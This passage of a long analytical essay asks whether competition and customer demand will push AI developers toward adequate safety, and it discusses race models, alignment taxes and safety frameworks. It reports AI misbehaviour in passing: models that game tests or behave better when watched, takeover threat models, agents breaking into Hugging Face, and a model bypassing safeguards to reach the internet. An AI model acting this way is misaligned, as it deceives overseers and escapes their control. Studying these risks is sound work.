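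The effect depends on how strong the selection is and on whether the optimists are wrong. People who work with the most capable models may be less worried because they know more. The selection is incomplete. Karnofsky, for example, went to work for Anthropic even though he considers the situation terrifying. Like the investor argument, this one is compatible with large safety budgets, because optimists will pay to solve the problems they think are real.

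### "Pretty close to a 0"

When Wiblin asked Karnofsky how far the world was from a rational response to AGI, Karnofsky rated humanity's response "probably pretty close to a 0" out of 10. He saw many parties building AI as fast as possible, mostly for money, and planning to deal with problems as they appeared. He would welcome that approach for almost any other technology, but he objects to it for AI because he thinks we may be about to create the second species ever able to transform the world, too quickly to learn from mistakes. If everyone agreed with him, he said, the world would probably pause development and then require a strong case that each further step was safe.

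Karnofsky also thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He rejected the common idea that they all want to slow down but can't trust one another to do it. He thinks Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, and he would expect progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies. If he is right, an agreement that lets companies slow down together would not be enough, because some companies would have to be forced to join.

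His score measures how far people's actions fall short of what he thinks they should do. Minimal safety effort would also fall far short of that, so the score doesn't show that current effort is minimal. In the same interview he praised safety work at several organisations and listed 39 projects he wanted to see happen. He also gave humanity roughly even odds of a good outcome if it stayed reckless, so he doesn't think low effort guarantees disaster.

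Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and that they have a large financial stake in the company. These ties give him little reason to exaggerate how badly the industry is behaving, but more reason to believe that Anthropic would achieve nothing by leaving the race. That claim therefore needs more independent support than his low score does.

### The least careful developer

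Most evidence about precautions describes what companies do on average, or what the best of them do. But a takeover might need only one misaligned system. If several developers can build a system powerful enough to take over, the danger may depend mainly on the least careful of them, since one company's tests don't make another company's model safer.

A company that ignores safety but is five years behind the leaders may never matter, because the leaders could use those years to build defences. The problem is more serious if the company is level with them or a few months behind, and it might even be in front, as Cotra feared. Karnofsky described a milder possibility, in which the dominant companies take one set of precautions and companies somewhat behind them take fewer and worse ones. Wiblin had just mentioned xAI, whose model Grok had recently started identifying as Hitler after an update.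 Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a safety policy and took some measures. He added that a mixed world like this could still be much safer than one in which nobody made an effort.

Careful developers might also be able to protect everyone else. Karnofsky suggested that if responsible companies had most of the resources, their AI systems could detect and counter rogue ones. The weakest-developer argument therefore holds only if a single misaligned system could do irreversible damage before the others stopped it, or if the others could not be trusted to try. Cotra's concern about models that have only learned to pass their tests matters here, because the leading companies' systems would be a poor defence if they were secretly misaligned too. Karnofsky thought humans would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

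Increasing the industry's total spending on safety does not answer this argument if one capable developer spends almost nothing. Rules that bind every developer would answer it, and Karnofsky, who otherwise favours pressuring individual companies, saw no way to reach low risk without government policy. But national laws would not be enough if Cotra is right that the developer racing ahead could be an authoritarian government.

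## Whether customers pay for the alignment that matters

Customers may discipline a careless developer sooner than any law does, because they can refuse to buy a model they don't trust. This is the main reason for thinking that companies will pay for alignment out of self-interest. The argument has four steps:

- The most valuable work an AI system could do, such as managing a company's accounts or rewriting its software, requires access to things the customer cares about.
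- Customers won't give that access to a system that ignores instructions, invents facts or does things they never authorised.
- A developer that makes its system more obedient and reliable can therefore sell more of it, or charge more.
- Developers will fund alignment research as long as the extra revenue exceeds the cost, and the revenue at stake will grow as systems become able to do more.

If this is right, spending on alignment will rise with capability even if nobody in the company worries about AI takeover. But that spending counts against a minimal-safety baseline only if making a system reliable at work also makes it less likely to seize control. Most of the dispute is about whether it does.

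### How instruction-following paid off

The best historical example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that raters prefer. Earlier language models only predicted text, so they might respond to a question by adding more questions. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred answers from a model trained to follow instructions over those from a GPT-3 model about a hundred times larger. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, estimated that this training made up only 5–20% of the total cost of the instruction-following version of GPT-3.

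However, companies didn't necessarily develop RLHF for the money. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a forum post, quotes Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, as saying that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because developers could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers. He expected RLHF to become more important, and thought that by then companies would have adopted it without safety researchers' help. RLHF is therefore good evidence that safety research can turn out to be profitable, but weaker evidence that companies will fund it before they can see the profit.

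Some people who worry about AI takeover regret the success of RLHF. They think it brought ChatGPT to market much earlier, which drew billions of dollars into developing more powerful systems and left less time to work on harder alignment problems.

### Alignment taxes and windfalls

Karnofsky partly attributed Anthropic's commercial success to the fact that many safety measures carry a small alignment tax. Other measures carry a larger one. Training an image-recognition system to withstand deliberately misleading pictures can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. Searching a model for hidden behaviour that never appears in normal use takes time and money without changing the product the customer gets. A system that avoids acquiring resources and influence may also earn less for its owner than one that pursues them.

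One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum uses the term "alignment windfall" for a measure that a company expects both to help align transformative AI and to improve its finances over the next 3–12 months. An alignment tax would also help with alignment, but would worsen the company's finances over the same period. RLHF looks like a windfall. Elicit's team proposes its own product as another example, though it has an interest in presenting the product this way. Elicit is an AI research assistant that splits a research task into small steps instead of giving the whole task to one large model. Users can check the steps, which makes the product more useful to people who need accurate answers, and small tasks are easier for people to supervise than large ones.

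Under this definition, a method for detecting concealed aims could prevent a catastrophe in ten years and still be a tax, because it would bring in no revenue during the first year. Companies can't exploit windfalls they don't know about, so researchers who find new ones could improve the precautions of even a company that is indifferent to AI takeover.

### Two arguments from 2023

Belfield (2023), in *If your AI model is going to sell*, made the commercial case for safety shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. In its internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield thought ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was safe, noting that it grew to over 100 million users without OpenAI having to take it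 down.

Other companies had been less successful. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made up academic papers. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it posted racist messages. Investors can react just as quickly. Alphabet briefly lost $100 billion in market value after a factual error appeared in an advertisement for Google's chatbot.

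The public noticed all of these faults within days. But a company may need to do little about a fault even after people notice it, as Belfield's own account of Microsoft's Bing chatbot shows. The chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and stopped the chatbot from answering questions about itself. It could keep selling the product without explaining what had gone wrong, and Belfield wrote that the cause of the behaviour remained unclear.

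Belfield recommended four practices that OpenAI had used for GPT-4:

- removing toxic material from the training data
- training the model with human feedback and automatic scoring rules
- selling access through a service that the company can monitor
- using moderators and software to catch harmful output

All four would fit within Magma's naive safety effort, so the minimal-safety baseline could still be right even if every company followed Belfield's advice and profited from it.

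According to a more ambitious argument made on AI safety forums in the same year, a developer who cared only about winning the race to AGI should still invest heavily in alignment. People can't reliably supervise a system that writes 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand, so existing methods would leave everyone unsure whether a superhuman system was safe. Governments and the public would be alarmed by then, and would not accept "probably not" as an answer to whether the system might go haywire. Supporters cited Covid-19 as an example of how quickly attitudes can change. Society hardly seemed to be paying attention in February 2020, and a few weeks later much of the United States was in lockdown. They argued that even a 50% chance of being unable to release a system would make a convincing solution to alignment extremely valuable.

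This argument relies on officials and public opinion more than on customers, so it shares the uncertainties of Barnett's forecast. Critics on the forums also replied that governments would find it much harder to regulate AI development than release. A company could speed up its own research with an unreleased system that no customer has to trust. And if alignment methods gave a company a competitive advantage, it might keep them secret, and then they would not make less careful developers any safer.

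### What customers can observe

The main objection to the commercial argument is that customers can reward only what they observe. They notice when a model invents a fact or refuses a reasonable request. But they would pay the same for a helpful model that shares their aims as for one that, like Alex, has learned what gets a high score, because they can't tell which is which. A company that responds to its customers would therefore have little commercial reason to look for deception.

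The objection matters to anyone who funds safety research, because companies are least likely to neglect the work that benefits them directly. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) accepts that alignment matters both commercially and for safety, and recommends that governments and others acting in the public interest specifically support the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

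A developer might overcome the objection by proving that its systems are aligned when its rivals' are not. In a forum discussion of Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a sceptic compared this to companies advertising their environmental and social records, which seems to have only a small effect on what people buy. A defender of the idea replied that ethical goods rarely benefit the buyer personally, whereas an aligned AI would. This is a good reply, because a customer who gives an AI access to a bank account has a selfish reason to care whether it steals.

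The sceptic answered that customers would still need to know which system was aligned, and that the technical argument might be so complicated that fewer than 500 people, or perhaps nobody, could check it. The defender expected customers to rely on a regulator or a specialist institute instead. People already do this with medicines, which few patients could evaluate themselves. But a medicine doesn't work differently because it is in a trial, whereas a deceptive model might behave better whenever it recognises a test, so certification would help customers only if the certifier could detect deception.

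Both sides later became slightly more pessimistic about customers. In 2025, several companies released capable models that sometimes lied blatantly, and people, including the sceptic, complained but used them anyway. OpenAI did withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, so complaints had some effect. The defender also suggested that customers might start to care about hidden aims if researchers caught AI systems in laboratory tests carrying out plans to gain power. That would give customers a reason to demand safer systems before they had suffered any harm.

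The strength of the commercial incentive therefore depends on whether the buyer notices a failure, whether the buyer suffers from it, and whether it appears while people can still correct it. These can come apart:

| Failure | Does the buyer notice? | Who suffers? | Can people correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a customer's files | Yes, quickly | Mainly the buyer | Usually, from backups |
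| A coding agent writes faulty software that passes the customer's tests | Often only much later | Mainly the buyer | Usually |
| A shop's sales assistant tells a shopper that a dangerous supplement is safe | Possibly not, because the sale goes through | Mainly the shopper | Perhaps not for that shopper |
| A model works faithfully until it can seize control | No | Everyone, including the buyer | No |

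Customers have strong reasons to pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete their files. They would also pay, probably a great deal, to avoid an AI takeover, but they can't tell which product would cause one, and they couldn't switch to another developer after a takeover.

### Who pays when a model goes wrong

Even when customers notice a fault, the company that trained the model may not bear the cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, used game theory to study this problem. One provider trains a language model, and several competing firms pay to use it in their own businesses. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give travellers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. All the companies maximise profit, and they make their choices in this order:

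1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Only the firms that buy the model face fines or damage to their reputations when accidents happen. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because these firms will pay more for a safer model.

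A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* sets the size of the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces that penalty. The provider's data counts for less than the firm's own because it is less relevant to the firm's work. If the firm adds *k* units and the provider supplies *n*, then *N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1.

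Each firm adds data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. If the provider has contributed less than (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)), the firm makes up the difference. Otherwise, it adds nothing. Here *λ* is the price of a unit of data, and *A* measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise.

Competing firms set a higher target than the one that would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm that lowers its costs takes sales from its rivals and ignores their loss when it decides how much to invest. With three firms, a product similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and *β* equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas give each firm a target about 29% above the one that maximises industry profit. Total investment in safety can still fall as competition increases, because each additional rival reduces the other firms' profits and lowers their targets.

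The provider may invest too little in training, which benefits every firm, because the firms keep part of that benefit when they bargain over fees. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and *ρ* is 0.5. As long as the firms are also investing, the provider supplies only about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more data, but their separate negotiations don't produce that result.

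Tsoy compared several remedies on the assumption that governments could enforce them perfectly:

- Minimum safety standards for the provider's model or the firms' versions of it never reduce total safety investment, but very strict standards could make firms stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.
- Larger fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits.
- Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but cost public money. A subsidy to the provider could also make up for what it fails to recover in fees, and the government could pay for part of it by taxing the companies that benefit.

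Tsoy's model covers lower-impact faults, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as developers add training data. It excludes catastrophic risks such as AI takeover. More data of the same kind might not reduce takeover risk at all if it taught a deceptive AI to avoid detection. The firms' investment is also high only relative to profit, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers.

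The provider's incentive to prevent a takeover could be even weaker. The provider is usually the company best placed to examine how a model was trained and how it works internally, but most of the people it would protect from a takeover don't pay it.

### When the customer's instructions are the problem

A business may also want a model to do something that harms the people who use it. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models responded to this conflict. They wrote 32 scenarios about health care, finance, law, travel and shopping, in which the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the user. They ran each scenario with five sets of business instructions, from neutral to extreme. The extreme instructions told the model that only revenue mattered and that it should omit warnings that might make a customer hesitate.

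One AI model played the user, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the user) to 10 (it fully followed the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure. Because Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the eight models they tested, they compared its scores with those of other models and of people. They found negligible bias and a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores.

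Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures. GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of scenarios, Llama 3.3 70B in 17%, Mistral Large in 26%, Qwen 3 235B in 27%, DeepSeek V3.2 in 29%, Gemini 3 Pro in 32% and Grok 4.1 in 41%. In one conversation, Grok told a user on blood thinners that there were no known interactions with a supplement, and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor. In another, Gemini recommended a cleaning product after writing in its reasoning that the product could produce toxic gas. The average score across all models was 1.08 with neutral instructions and about six times as high with extreme ones.

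Five of the eight models followed harmful instructions significantly more often in scenarios where the possible harm was greater, and the other three showed no significant difference.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Petrova and Burden label them as results for the extreme instructions, but also report more than 350 catastrophic conversations. Running eight models once through each of the 32 scenarios with the extreme instructions would produce only 256 conversations, so the percentages may include results from milder instructions. Commercial pressure also doesn't explain every failure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria and invent a cover story for their parents, even with neutral instructions that told it to put customers' safety first. All the scenarios were simulations in English.

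These results complicate the claim that customers will pay for obedience, because the obedient model was the harmful one in most of these scenarios. A business that feared lawsuits might prefer a model that refused to mislead shoppers, but a less scrupulous business might consider the refusal a defect. Petrova and Burden measured how models behave, not which ones businesses buy, so their experiment doesn't show which preference is more common. Companies can sell models that mostly resist such instructions, as they do with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But testers can provoke and observe this kind of misbehaviour, so a good result is only weak evidence about whether a model is concealing its aims.

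### Unreliable agents on the market in 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should be a good test of whether unreliability costs developers money. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tredger (2026), in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, reported that the incident had changed how security professionals talked about agents but had not reduced enthusiasm for them. The article relies on the professionals' impressions rather than sales figures, and several of them work for companies that sell security or data products. The break-in also harmed Hugging Face rather than the businesses that buy OpenAI's agents, so those businesses had less reason to stop buying them.

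*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September over unauthorised behaviour, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, even though the model was much better at completing tasks. This fits the commercial argument, since customers can't safely give valuable work to a system that exceeds its authority. But OpenAI may have been more worried about regulators, or about the damage the model could do, than about losing sales. OpenAI also acted before customers could choose, so we don't know how many would have bought the model anyway.

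## Whether competition wears precautions down

A developer may want to take more precautions than its customers demand and still drop some because a rival is close behind. Every developer could be in this position at once, preferring that all of them be careful but fearing that being careful alone means losing to someone who isn't. If so, sincere concern about safety among the people who run AI companies would be poor evidence of how careful those companies will be.

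### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down.

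After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity and ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

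The range of capabilities, *μ*, determines how much a team gains by taking fewer precautions. When *μ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. When *μ* is close to 0, the teams are almost level, and none of them takes precautions.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because the researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

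Suppose *n* teams have the same level of safety *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But there is a 1/*n* chance that it would have won anyway, in which case the cut only adds a risk of disaster, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

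### Two teams, with numbers

In an example with two teams and invented values, *μ* and *e* both equal 1. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5.

Suppose one team lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its AI works 90% of the time, so its payoff rises to about 0.54. The careful team's payoff falls to about 0.41, which gives it a reason to cut its own precautions. The two teams reach equilibrium when both have lowered their safety to 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but half of all victories now end in disaster, so each team's payoff is 0.25, half what it was at the start.

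In this example, each team is tempted to make small cuts to safety. A team that went straight from complete safety to 0.5 while its rival stayed careful would get about 0.44, less than it had before. An agreement between the two teams would therefore have to prevent small cuts as well as large ones, and small cuts are harder to detect.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for some other invented values:

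| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised them. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to skip precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its level of safety is only its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have reason to drop enough precautions to overtake it. Two excellent teams that are evenly matched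 are therefore more dangerous than an excellent team far ahead of a mediocre one.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

These percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but they aren't estimates of real risk. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down and that the race has a single winner. An enmity of 1 is also extreme. Most executives would presumably rather lose a market than die in a catastrophe, though someone who expects a rival's victory to bring a dictatorship might come close to it. The formula for teams that know only their own capability is least convincing when enmity is low. With two teams, *μ* at 1 and no enmity, it still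 gives a 33% chance of disaster, even though neither team would gain anything by beating the other and both could choose complete safety.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied similar reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that a company has ordinary reasons to make its products safe, including sales, reputation, lawsuits and regulation. A company certain to be first would invest in safety as much as these reasons justified. Competition reduces that investment because the company could instead spend the time and money on getting ahead, and coming first is worth more than coming second.

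They asked why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a system is, and companies can move to another country to avoid national rules. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a catastrophe that would do far more damage than it could pay for.

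Their analysis of cooperation uses four payoffs for a company with one rival:

- *a*, if both are careful
- *b*, if only the company itself is careful
- *c*, if only the rival is careful
- *d*, if neither is careful

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better by being careful when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Askell and colleagues derived five factors from this that make cooperation easier:

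- High trust: each company is confident that the other will be careful (*p* is high).
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (*a* is high).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't (*b* is not too low).
- Low advantage: a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival (*c* is low).
- Shared downside: both do badly if neither is careful (*d* is low).

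Rivals who are less hostile to each other can cooperate with much less trust, as the two-team illustration shows. Suppose the teams can choose only complete safety or a safety level of 0.5. If enmity is 1, a team should choose complete safety only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. If enmity is 0.5, the required chance falls to about 11%.

Companies can cooperate in this sense by agreeing on a minimum standard of testing, and still compete on everything else. Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the others' lapses later. But if AI advances very quickly, they may not get that chance, and the situation will be closer to a one-time interaction.

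Askell and colleagues analysed what they described as more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they did not predict a race to the bottom. In many markets being first brings no such advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. They also pointed out that industries sometimes police themselves. This may work best when it isn't entirely voluntary. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's safety programme, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

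### Whether everyone wants to slow down

Careful companies can escape a race by agreement only if every company in it would prefer the agreement to the race. Karnofsky thinks this isn't true of AI, and he told 80,000 Hours that the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cutting precautions whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Karnofsky suggested that some people building AI might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of creating the most successful business in history. He compared a safety-minded company in the race to a person fighting back against tigers in the wilderness, who isn't betraying the tigers because they were never going to cooperate.

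Wiblin suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019, when there were only a few leading developers and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he thought that even then, if everyone who shared his concerns had withdrawn, progress would have slowed only moderately and people would have made little use of the extra time. Wiblin then raised the possibility that executives are more worried in private than they admit. Karnofsky doubted it, based on what he knew of their private conversations, and said he would be very surprised if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

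The two descriptions differ in how a developer ranks the four outcomes. In this illustration, 4 is the outcome the developer likes best and 1 the outcome it likes least:

| Developer's situation | Both careful | Only it is careful | Only the rival is careful | Neither careful | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | It cuts precautions, but would welcome an agreement that binds both |
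| Careful if others are | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | It is careful if it trusts the rival enough |
| Unworried about the risk | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | It cuts precautions and would refuse an agreement |
| The precaution pays for itself | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | It is careful whatever the rival does |

The dispute is mostly about whether developers would rather have everyone be careful than nobody. The industry could easily contain both developers in a prisoner's dilemma, who would prefer that, and unworried developers, who wouldn't.

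Even if Karnofsky is right that some developers never wanted to slow down, competition can still wear down the precautions of those that are worried. A worried developer knows that an unworried rival won't be careful, so it can only choose between being careful alone and joining the race. If being careful alone is the worst outcome, it will cut its precautions too.

Karnofsky places his hopes in precautions like those in the last row of the table. A company can put a lot of work into making a safety measure cheap and practical, and its competitors may then adopt it. He compared this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal. RLHF and related training methods have spread throughout the industry in this way, though he acknowledged that some people consider them commercial improvements rather than safety measures.

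Karnofsky also cited a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade food companies to buy only eggs from cage-free hens. Companies often agreed quickly, because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He put adherence to the pledges at around 50%, maybe more. He said such campaigns aim to improve a situation without necessarily making it good, and he would accept that kind of improvement from AI companies.

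Safety can also help a company recruit. Karnofsky said that many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to spend effort on safety, and that their talent lets the company do this and still keep up with its competitors. Those competitors may then have to become more responsible to attract the same people. But when Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might leave no spare capacity for safety within a few years, Karnofsky called it "a very strong possibility".

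Competition is least likely to erode precautions that take little time or money, so Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to expect some safety effort. It is a weaker reason to expect slow precautions, such as delaying a release to study a model that misbehaved, because a developer that delays loses months to its competitors however good its engineering is.

### The price of slowing down in 2026

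Two leading developers slowed down in the autumn of 2026 while others were free to continue. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote that the setback had led to "costly delays".

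How much a six-week delay matters depends on how far apart the companies are. Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead for safety work, assumes a lead of two to nine months. Six weeks would take up most of a two-month lead but only about 15% of a nine-month one. In the race model, a company with a two-month lead also has more reason to cut its precautions than one with a nine-month lead, so companies are most tempted to skip a delay when it would take up the largest share of their lead.

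Anthropic's share price doesn't show the cost. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November and was worth $2 trillion that day, but Scripps News put its value at around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. That fall of about a third came during a wider sell-off in AI shares, and newly listed companies often have unstable prices. Anthropic had also kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months, so it still had new products to sell.

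Customer data would be a better guide if they covered enough time, but the reported shift in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, rests on a single day. One day's figures can't distinguish customers who left because a company held back a model from those who were trying a competitor's new release or responding to a price change. Data on the same customers' spending over several months, before and after a delay, would be much clearer evidence.

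The delays are evidence against the strongest claims about competition, because both companies gave up time without any guarantee that others would do the same. But the delays lasted only weeks. Business Standard reported that OpenAI acted after one of its models bypassed security safeguards to get access to the internet, so its pause may be better evidence of how it responds to an incident than of how careful it is beforehand. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not a response to any incident.

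Both companies acknowledged that delay can put a developer at a disadvantage and asked for common rules. OpenAI complained that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Its complaint reflects the lack of trust that Askell and colleagues described, and suggests that OpenAI's leaders would prefer everyone to be careful. But asking for rules requires little sacrifice from a company, and it isn't evidence about developers that haven't asked.

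OpenAI also published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a shared measure of capability. In the race model, however, sharing information about capabilities can increase the danger, because a company that learns its rival is close has more reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues find that information about precautions has the opposite effect, because a company that knows its rival is being careful is freer to be careful too. Companies may need to share both kinds of information to set safety requirements at particular levels of capability, but trust comes from the information about precautions.

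### Whether competition law prevents a joint slowdown

Developers that want to slow down together may worry that antitrust (competition) law forbids it. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from colluding at their customers' expense. If car makers agreed to delay new models, for example, buyers would have fewer choices and might pay more. An agreement among AI companies to delay new AI models could look similar, even if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

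Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from useful cooperation. This could happen even if their fears are legally unfounded, since a company may avoid an agreement that its lawyers can't confidently approve. Anthropic raised the problem in a 2024 submission to a US government agency, asking regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination existing law allows. Felstead writes that, until 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers.

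The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead's list of possible collaborations includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents, sharing safety methods and pooling computing power. Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a pilot exercise in 2025, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft, have an arrangement for sharing information.

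The list also includes an agreement to pause development if a model crosses certain safety thresholds. Such an agreement would do more than any other form of cooperation to remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. It is also the hardest to distinguish from an ordinary agreement to restrict output, which Felstead names among the main antitrust concerns. The law may therefore discourage companies from agreeing on the most expensive precaution while leaving them free to cooperate on cheap ones.

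Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation modelled on existing arrangements for joint research and information sharing. Either could make a joint pause easier for companies that already want one, but neither would oblige other companies to join.

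## What developers promised and how the promises changed

If competition weakens safety precautions, developers should promise them readily while the dangers are distant, then find the promises harder to keep as the dangers get closer. Frontier developers have made enough public promises since 2023 to test this prediction.

Developers made their most far-reaching promise in May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined by February 2025. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

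Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to state when a risk would become "intolerable", and the details were due before another summit in France in early 2025.

A company that kept its promise not to develop models it judged too dangerous would not be racing forward in Cotra's sense. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so it also controls how strict the promise is.

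The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that published safety frameworks in 2025, but added that implementation can be mixed. The French company Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety.

### One threshold and its safeguard

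Anthropic published one of the first frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules, and the rule about chemical and biological weapons shows how they worked:

1. Anthropic named a dangerous capability, which was giving serious help to would-be weapon makers with fairly modest resources and expertise.
2. It named the safeguards that a model with this capability would need, and called them AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.
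3. It tested new models for the capability.
4. If a model had the capability, Anthropic had to put the safeguards in place.

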